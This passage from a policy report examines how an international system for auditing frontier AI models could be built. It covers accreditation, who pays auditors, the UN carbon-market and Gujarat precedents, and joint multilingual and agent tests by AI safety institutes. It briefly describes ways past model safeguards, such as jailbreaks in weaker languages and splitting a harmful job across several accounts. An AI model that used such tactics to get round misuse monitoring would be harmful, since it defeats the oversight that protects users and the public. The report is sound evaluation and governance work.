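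The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly, announcing a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, after talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

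A hotline for incidents can work without either side examining the other's models. It might also be a first step towards an audit, because two governments that exchange incident reports need shared terms and will want to know whether the reports are true. But a bilateral channel is of little use to Kenya unless the two powers pass on what they learn.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 includes most of the world's largest economies, among them the United States and China. At a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, its ministers approved a statement on AI that points away from an international auditor. They asked each government to write its own rules for emerging technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over them, though the same sentence allows for "engagement in international discussions".

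The ministers did support some things that auditors need. They encouraged members to advance measurement science for AI and said that AI could help reduce duplicate testing across markets. But they also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Consumers can judge many qualities of a product, but a patient in a Kenyan hospital cannot tell whether the model that manages the waiting list can help someone break into the hospital's computers.

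All 20 members agreed to the text, according to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the leaders of four of those members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, signed the call for mandatory testing and for exploring an international institution. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, but comparing them suggests how much these four governments gave up to reach consensus with the United States, which hosted the ministers.

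Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham argues Britain can be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

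Britain is relying heavily on this plan. The government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense for a country that hosts few frontier developers, but it also weakens Britain's position as a broker, because its call for other countries to accept independent checks would be more convincing if British law already required them.

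The larger problem is that the G20 decides by consensus and has no treaty, permanent secretariat or staff. Even a strong compact would be a promise that another body would have to carry out. The G20 has often given such work to the OECD, as it did with tax. If the compact asked the OECD to turn "independent safety checks" into a programme open to all G20 members, China would be included from the start and the result would be hard to present as a project of rich democracies. But the United States could remove the word "independent" before anyone signed, and its position in September suggests it would try.

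### A small club or universal membership

A small group of capable states could start sooner, agree on stricter tests and share sensitive results with less risk of a leak. Britain has already moved in this direction. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). One competent institute can attract partners without a treaty. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

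Universal membership also lets more countries help write the tests. Countries that do so are more likely to believe the results, and they bring knowledge of languages and conditions that a small group would miss. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September, while only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier. Most of those countries will never host a frontier developer, so they would have no say in a group limited to states that do.

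Universal talks, however, tend to produce weaker texts, and the number of states involved is only part of the reason. The G20 has about as many members as the September call had signatories at its launch, but its text was much weaker on testing. Whether the United States had to agree seems to have mattered more than how many governments took part. Leaving out small countries would therefore do little to speed things up, and a club that included Kenya would probably be no slower than one without it.

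A practical arrangement would be a technical club that is required to report to the UN and open to any country that meets published conditions. The OECD's chemical testing system and the IEA both started small, and the UN panel could turn the club's findings into advice for countries outside it. The conditions would have to be about competence and security. If they were about alliances, China could rightly call the club exclusionary, and the countries left out would find China's own organisation in Shanghai more attractive.

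Such a club could examine many leading Chinese models even if China did not join. Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so testers in Britain or Kenya can download a model and examine it without the Chinese government's permission. They would still not see the training records, the developer's internal tests or anything unreleased. The most capable American models are closed, and outsiders can test them properly only if the developer cooperates or the American government compels it to. The club could therefore begin auditing frontier models without China, but it would not get far without the cooperation of either the American government or the American companies.

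## How auditors would be accredited, paid and checked

None of the possible hosts has enough people who can test a frontier model, so private firms and national institutes would probably do much of the auditing. A country such as Kenya would then depend on auditors it had never dealt with, and someone would have to check that they were competent and honest. Governments already have a system for checking whether laboratories and certifiers are competent. Honesty is harder to check, and the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor.

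### The accreditation chain

A national accreditation body examines the laboratories and certifiers in its country, and accreditation bodies from other countries examine that body. A British importer can therefore rely on a test from a Kenyan laboratory it knows nothing about, if a recognised body has accredited the laboratory.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, has run the top of this chain since 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certifiers, and a sister organisation for laboratories, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Older accreditations remain valid, and six regional groups, two of them African, still help to organise the examinations. *Global Accreditation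 Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists what the system covers, from laboratories and inspectors to biobanks.

Global ACI does not accredit auditors itself. National bodies do that, for example ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain. Each link in the chain has its own standard, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

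| Standard | Who has to meet it | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | National accreditation bodies | A body that accredits AI auditors |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A team that measures a model's hacking ability |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A team that examines how a developer protects its weights |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | A firm that certifies one version of a model |
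| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that certifies how a developer manages its AI work |

A frontier AI auditor might need several of these accreditations, because an audit can include tests, inspections and a certificate.

The accreditation chain would be hard to staff for frontier AI. To accredit a laboratory to run hacking tests, a national body needs assessors who can tell a good test from a poor one. The foreign experts who examine that body need to be able to judge its assessors. The assessors and the foreign experts would all come from the small group of people who could run the tests themselves.

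### What a management certificate covers

Developers can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that covers how they manage their work but not what their models can do. To be certified, an organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The Kenyan hospitals could be certified under the same standard as the American developer. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for the certifiers, including how much their auditors must know about AI.

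Suppose a developer's policy is to test each new model for hacking ability and have a senior manager approve the result. A certifier would check that the developer ran the test and that the manager approved the result, but would not normally repeat the test. If the policy set the limit for acceptable hacking ability far too high, the developer could follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

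Tests of the finished model cannot detect some kinds of tampering with training data, according to *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole development process, as regulators do for medicines and nuclear power. An audit system would therefore need both auditors who certify management and auditors who test models. But a management certificate is much easier to get, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a safety test.

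### How an AI auditor would apply

The UN has accredited private auditors before, under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon-credit scheme that grew out of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The UN's climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, supports it. The 2022 version of UNFCCC's *CDM accreditation procedure* is detailed enough to show how an AI auditor might apply. Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi wants to test how models handle medical notes in Swahili:

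1. The laboratory chooses a scope. CDM auditors apply by industrial sector, so the laboratory could apply for Swahili medical tests and leave out hacking.
2. It sends in its documents and a fee of $15,000, half of which it can pay later. Assessors read the documents and ask for anything that is missing.
3. A team leader and two other assessors visit the laboratory's main office. They check that the staff have the right skills and that the laboratory can do the work in practice. The laboratory corrects the faults they find.
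4. An expert panel reads the team's report and makes a recommendation to a governing board, which decides. Accreditation lasts five years.
5. During those years assessors examine at least three of the laboratory's real audits and return to its office twice.
6. The board can order a spot check at any time. If the results are bad, it can put the laboratory under observation, suspend it or withdraw its accreditation. A suspended laboratory gets at most 12 months to respond. Before a suspension or withdrawal, it can ask for an independent review and a hearing.

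Assessing a first application takes 18 person-days. At the CDM's rate of $400 a day, the laboratory would pay $5,600 for the work the application fee does not cover, plus travel. People who can judge a test of a frontier model would charge far more.

The laboratory pays the assessors directly, which creates the same conflict of interest one level up. The CDM limits this conflict because the secretariat chooses the assessors and their fee does not depend on what they find.

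Under the CDM, assessors examine an auditor's real work only after the board has accredited the auditor. For AI, it would be safer to examine some work before accreditation, since few applicants will have a long record. Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests in which each measures an identical sample. Applicants could likewise all test the same model, and the board could compare their results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests measuring audit quality by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

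Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for auditors in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the qualification could do limited technical work under someone who has it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest recruiting academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could benefit from the income.

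To protect independence, a lead auditor should own no shares in the developer. Other members of the team would only have to disclose theirs, because many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. People who move between developers and auditors should wait for a cooling-off period, during which someone who has just left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

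In other industries, an auditor may also have to limit how much of its income comes from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An auditor that earned all its income from frontier developers, in equal amounts, would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit, or seven to meet a 15% limit. There are hardly that many developers at the frontier. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take other work. An auditor with three frontier clients each paying €2 million would need a total income of at least €20 million to meet the 10% limit.

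### What went wrong in the UN's carbon market

Under the CDM, a company could invest in a project that cut emissions in a developing country, such as a wind farm in China, and receive carbon credits to sell. Private auditors first checked that the project met the rules and later confirmed how much it had reduced emissions. They had the most difficulty judging whether the project would have gone ahead without the credits, in which case the credits did not represent an extra cut in emissions.

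Under the clean development mechanism, projects chose and paid their own auditors. An Executive Board supervised the mechanism and decided which auditors to accredit. The board had ten members and ten alternates from different regions, and when they could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, according to UNFCCC's *Possible changes to the modalities and procedures for the clean development mechanism* (2014).

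In November 2008 assessors made a spot check on DNV, a Norwegian firm that had validated close to half of all registered projects. They found five breaches of procedure, according to Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*. International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended* reports that the Board's reasons for suspending DNV included using staff without the right technical expertise and failing to document decisions. International Rivers, a campaign group, had been calling on the Board to punish auditors. The Board lifted the suspension in February 2009.

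The Board also suspended SGS UK in September 2009 and the German firm TÜV SÜD in March 2010, along with part of a small Korean auditor's accreditation, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*. TÜV SÜD was the second-largest validator and had approved 1,147 projects, nearly a fifth of the total. The Board later suspended JACO in nine industrial sectors.

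The TÜV SÜD case is the most relevant to AI. Assessors found that the firm had approved some projects despite its own doubts that they needed the credits. The CDM Executive Board decided that this cast doubt on whether the firm could give a sound opinion free of "undue pressure" (*TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension*). It did not say where the pressure came from, but the people who stood to gain from an approval were paying the firm. The Board also objected that TÜV SÜD considered three months' work in a technical area enough to qualify someone. An AI accreditor that adopted a stricter rule might struggle to find qualified applicants for the newest kinds of test.

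A suspended auditor could continue to work on existing contracts but could not submit new projects or requests for credits. Its clients had to wait, even if they had done nothing wrong. The problem was worst when auditors were scarce. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) says that in late 2008 some industrial sectors had three or fewer accredited auditors, which caused long delays. The Board responded by accrediting more firms, and there were 27 by September 2009. The panel concluded that the Board could then suspend one or two and projects would still have enough auditors to choose from. If only three auditors were capable of auditing AI models, it would be very hard to suspend any of them.

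### Why the UN did not change who pays

The CDM Accreditation Panel also considered having the Board hire the auditors instead of the projects. It agreed that this would remove the temptation to please the client, but listed six difficulties:

- Auditors could not plan their staffing, and the Board might give work to a firm that had no capacity for it.
- The Board might not know about a firm's other dealings with a project.
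- The Board might be legally liable for an auditor's mistakes.
- Auditors might dispute how the Board shared out the work.
- Running the system fairly would take a lot of administration.
- Someone would have to decide how to pay the auditors.

The panel recommended that projects continue to hire their auditors, but under stricter rules, including a ban on firms auditing clients for whom they had done other work, such as consulting. In 2013 the Board added an "under observation" status and criteria for suspending auditors, so it had milder options than full suspension. But the central conflict of interest remained, because projects still hired their own auditors. Carbon Market Watch (2014), a campaign group, was still asking for a UN body to assign and pay them.

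The successor scheme under the Paris Agreement had accredited 17 auditors by July 2026, including TÜV SÜD, according to the UNFCCC. TÜV SÜD's accreditation may mean that a suspension can make a firm improve without driving it out of the market, but it could also mean that the UN cannot manage without the large firms.

Legal liability was probably the most serious of the panel's six difficulties. Most of the others were administrative, and an Indian state was already testing a way to deal with several of them.

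### The trial in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports their emissions to the regulator.

The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Each audit team needed specified degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could expel firms that filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably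 skipping measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half into a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, giving more plants to firms with more teams.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
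3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

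| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of repeat readings were above it. The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it (see table). "Just under" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

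Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of 34 in the second year. Comparisons within the same firm still showed higher readings under the reformed system. The same auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot explain the result.

Factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

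The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with repeat visits. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

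### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The main difference in AI is the small number of auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited the plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. If only two organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, random assignment does little to stop a developer from building a close relationship with its auditor.

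Repeat tests of AI models are also harder to interpret than those in Gujarat. Auditors and colleges there used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. With AI models, a large gap may only mean that one team wrote better prompts. Paying auditors according to how closely they agree could therefore cost a team money for finding a danger that others had missed. An accreditor could instead reward auditors for finding serious faults that a second team can reproduce.

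Repeat tests would be affordable, though. The hypothetical inspectorate with 30 audits a year needed about 65 full-time auditors. Repeating 20% of the audits in full would add six audits a year and require about 13 more auditors, and repeating only selected tests would require fewer. It would be harder to find people who did not work on the original audit and are not hoping for a job with the developer.

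A Gujarat factory that submitted no audit risked closure, although about 30% of plants submitted none in any one year. AI developers, by contrast, mostly take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access to future models. Paying the evaluator from a central fund would not remove that pressure unless the developer also had to give access to whichever auditor it was assigned.

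But collecting money from a few rich companies is easier than collecting it from hundreds of small factories. Stein and colleagues put the estimated €32 million a year for 65 auditors at less than 0.2% of the American generative AI industry's revenue in 2024. Even if AI auditors cost three times as much, a levy on developers could pay for them. The Kenyan hospitals would benefit without having to commission an audit.

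Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and the businesses that use AI. They expect insurers to want accurate audits because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. This is reasonable, but an insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover. If Kenyan patients were unlikely to sue an American developer, its insurer would have little reason to pay for tests in Swahili. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay, but want to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

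The evidence from Gujarat is strong enough to make central assignment and payment of auditors the starting point for an AI audit system. The trial is the only randomised test among the precedents here, and the ordinary audits failed even though the written rules were fairly strict. A pilot with a few developers could show whether random assignment works with so few AI auditors.

### An auditor of auditors

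In the United States, a private non-profit body called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of company accounts. Congress created it through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects the work of audit firms and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its standards.

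Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI to accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke accreditations. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work. The body would need a government's authority to punish auditors, but as a private organisation it could pay more than a government and change its methods faster. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members so that no single country controls it.

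The proposal builds on existing practice and gives due weight to the shortage of skills. But many of its co-authors work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to have outsiders write the independence rules, though it does not make the co-authors wrong, and they know the problems first-hand. The paper itself says that the industry and its auditors should not dominate the new body's board.

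A more serious weakness is that American companies still choose and pay their auditors under the PCAOB system. The PCAOB therefore mostly serves as a check on auditors' work, as the repeat visits did in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDM | The project | The project | UN assessors |
| US company accounts | The company | The company | PCAOB inspectors |
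| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
| Frontier AI today | Usually the developer | Donors and developers | No oversight body |

A body that oversees auditors would work better if it also assigned them and paid them from a levy. Developers would probably resist this, partly because they would have to reveal secrets to a firm they had not chosen. They could keep a limited right to object to the assigned auditor, like the right applicants have under the CDM if they identify a conflict of interest.

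Auditors might also be made to pay for their mistakes. In 2014 the UN considered making CDM auditors compensate for credits they should not have approved. The threat of a large bill would encourage care. But Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear of a lawsuit. They suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as someone remains liable for harm. Capping damages, perhaps at a multiple of the audit fee, might be a workable compromise.

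### Keeping standards up to date

An accreditor needs standards to judge auditors against, but AI changes quickly enough to make them obsolete. Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards are "actively harmful" because organisations publish inconsistent ones that soon go out of date. They prefer a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, like the boards that maintain accounting rules.

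The best example is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. The companies that tested the underlying models had not foreseen this use, so they did not test for it. New software had let the same models do more. A standard that listed the right tests in 2022 would have been badly incomplete a few months later.

This argument supports having a standards board more strongly than it supports doing without standards. An accreditor has to specify what a laboratory is competent to do, and a developer deserves to know the criteria before an audit begins. Each audit could use the version of the standards in force on its starting date. Accreditation bodies can also grant a laboratory a "flexible scope", which lets it update its methods within a field without a full application for every change and explain its reasoning at the next visit.

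The CDM revised its accreditation procedure six times between 2013 and 2022. An AI board would have to revise its rules much more often, though small laboratories like the one in Nairobi would then spend more of their time keeping up. Manheim and colleagues want the people whom AI affects to help write the standards, which would slow the board down. The board could let specialists change a hacking test within weeks, while consulting more widely on what counts as an acceptable result.

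### One international accreditor or many national ones

A single international accreditor could apply the same rules to every auditor and withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation everywhere on the same day. Such a body can act against a powerful firm. The CDM's Board suspended DNV when DNV had validated close to half of the projects. A national accreditor might hesitate to suspend the only firm in its country that can test frontier models, especially if local developers needed that firm's reports to sell abroad.

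An international accreditor is also more exposed to politics. On the CDM's Board, three of the ten members can block a decision that goes to a vote. An AI board with American and Chinese members might struggle to suspend a firm from either country. The accreditor would also need to recruit assessors from scratch, and any delays in its work would affect every country.

National accreditors already have staff, laws and procedures. Their global network includes bodies from both the United States and China, which is rare among the arrangements an AI audit system could build on. A laboratory in Nairobi could apply to Kenya's accreditation body and spend less on travel. But when accreditors from other countries visit that body, they check how it accredits laboratories in general and might never look closely at an AI test.

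A national body can also oversee auditors in other countries. The PCAOB inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China did not give it full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Under a 2020 American law, Chinese companies faced removal from the exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. The United States succeeded because those companies wanted American investors. The EU might be able to make similar demands of AI auditors, but Kenya could not.

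Whether national bodies or a single international one should accredit auditors probably depends on the test. National bodies could accredit laboratories for routine and local work, such as running automated tests or checking how a model handles medical notes in Swahili, because many organisations could qualify. For tests of hacking or biological weapons, there may be fewer than ten capable organisations in the world. A single international accreditor makes more sense for these tests, because otherwise dozens of national bodies would each have to learn how to judge the same few applicants. It could also assign the auditors and arrange repeat tests. If the United States refused to take part, the accreditor could still approve American auditors who applied voluntarily, but it could not make an American developer give them access.

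## What would be tested, and how reliable the tests are

Accredited auditors would still need to know which models to examine and what to look for, and countries receiving their reports would need to know how far to trust the results. National AI institutes have run three joint tests since 2024, which give some idea of how reliable such testing is.

### Which models qualify

An international body could not audit every model, so it would need a threshold. Four kinds are in use or under discussion:

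| Threshold | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training starts | Gains from better algorithms or from more computing during use; small specialised models |
| Measured capability | Closest to the danger itself | Abilities that nobody tested for or that a weak test failed to bring out |
| Number of users | Finds models whose ordinary faults affect many people | Unreleased models and downloaded copies |
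| Developer's revenue or spending | Easy to check, and spares small firms | Dangerous models from small developers |

Compute is a common choice, but it is becoming a worse guide. The early rules counted the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Brundage and colleagues point out that two other uses now matter more than they did: reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for successful work, and test-time compute, which the model uses while it answers. A developer can increase test-time compute after an audit without new training.

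A capability threshold avoids this problem but is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short screening test would help, although a developer that ran its own would have little reason to try hard. General tests can also miss a narrow model, for example one that performs poorly on most tasks but is very good at designing viruses.

The number of users matters for models that are no longer at the frontier, because a two-year-old model could still be used to rank every patient in Kenya's hospitals. The EU's AI Act treats access by 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of wide reach. But a model with no outside users can still be dangerous if the developer uses it internally or someone steals it.

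The strictest duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI apply to developers that both have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. This spares start-ups, but it would also miss a small team that cheaply retrained a published model to be more dangerous.

A combination of criteria would work better than any single threshold. Developers could be required to declare models above a compute threshold, a short capability test could decide whether a full audit follows, and a threshold based on the number of users could bring in older models. Missing a dangerous model usually does far more harm than running an unnecessary screening test, so the screening threshold should be low. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert regulators could quickly exempt models that a threshold catches by mistake. The audit body should also be able to add models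 that fall below the threshold.

### What the auditors would examine

A full audit would have five objects, and each needs different evidence:

1. Dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone grow a pathogen. Auditors need results from tests with the safeguards off, a record of how hard the testers tried, and human scores for comparison.
2. The model's conduct, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. The evidence is long transcripts of the model at work, including some from real use.
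3. Safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, filters and the monitoring of accounts. Skilled people have to attack the product that customers get.
4. Security of the weights. Auditors need attempted break-ins, access logs and interviews with staff.
5. The developer's risk management. Auditors compare its written policies with records of what it decided before each release.

Outside evaluators have concentrated on the first of these and, increasingly, the second. Brundage and colleagues found little outside work on whether safeguards are strong enough against a defined threat, and knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Some safeguards are also hard to test through access arranged with the developer. For example, an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. Auditors have to use ordinary accounts,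 without special treatment, to find out whether the developer would notice.

Brundage and colleagues would also assess social harms, such as addiction to AI. Measuring these requires data on users collected over months, which tests of a model cannot provide.

Few auditors could examine everything in equal depth. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests. For a frontier model, that probably means starting with dangerous capabilities. If a model cannot help with a biological weapon, the filter that blocks such requests matters much less.

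### Whether local languages belong in a global test

Tests of safeguards should cover many languages, because an attacker can choose the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest. Anyone with translation software can exploit a gap in the Swahili safeguards, wherever they live.

To look for such gaps, institutes from nine members of the international network ran the second joint test on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). A full set for one language had 699 prompts.

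Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Swahili, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions.

The results come from a single run with few human graders, so small differences between languages mean little. Translation also caused problems. For instance, a Telugu prompt that keeps its English names mixes two languages in a way a local user might not. Vij and colleagues concluded that prompts need adapting to each culture, which is a good reason to have local institutes write them.

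A later joint test of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, found that only one of the two models did better in English than in other languages. Auditors therefore cannot estimate how a model will do in other languages by testing it in English and subtracting a fixed margin.

In the agent test, graders had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The answer depends partly on a country's law and medical practice, so a single global answer would be wrong in some countries. A global test could include misuse prompts in many languages and leave local uses, such as ranking Kenyan patients, to national modules.

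### How far laboratories' results differ

In the first joint test, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public questions. One set contained school maths problems. Another tested reading, and included questions that the text did not answer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores:

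| Institute | School maths (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths scores came from a mistake in the testing. When the institutes compared their code and transcripts, they found that their software extracted the model's answers in different ways and allowed it different amounts of reasoning. Fixing these differences made the scores converge.

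The reading scores differed because the American institute wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. If a rule had set a threshold at 80, one institute would have placed the model above it and two below.

The third test, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that agents add more sources of error. In one half of the test, the UK's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. The better model solved about two-thirds of the 79 easier tasks but only about a tenth of the 40 harder ones. The choice of tasks mattered far more than most of the settings the institutes varied. For example, doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference. But when testers increased the randomness of the better model's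 output from 0.55 to 1.15 on the usual scale, its average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39%.

Some tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Another required a file from the internet that the agents could not reach, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The search was crude, and a better model might have found a way around some of the faults. Still, the faults probably made the models look less capable than they were, and in an audit of hacking ability, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

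Repeating each task gave much more reliable results than a single attempt would have. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 easier tasks, and the other did so on 39. The benefit of repetition levelled off after about five attempts.

The other half of the test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the tasks. On average, one model passed 46% and the other 23%.

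These figures measure more than safety. A model also failed if it refused a harmless request, and some technical failures counted against it. In English, the agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only 156 tasks, chance can move a score of 46% by about eight points in either direction.

Seah and colleagues also checked whether two other AI models could replace human graders. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so automated grading works worst in some of the languages where a central auditor would have the most trouble hiring human graders.

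The models the institutes named are now far behind the frontier, so the results are better evidence about the state of testing than about the safety of current models.

### Why the protocol must be fixed in advance

The test setup can change a model's score substantially. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test (not a safety test) made up of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. The Astra version of the model got that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

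OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains much of the effect with results from an earlier model. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

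OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize then also found that the setup had a large effect. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, says that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. With the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5% at a low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. A threshold based on training compute would miss this difference.

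ARC Prize had defended the standard setup as the fairest way to compare developers, The Decoder reported. It now publishes results from both the standard and adapted setups. This is sensible because the standard setup shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted one is closer to what customers can get out of a model.

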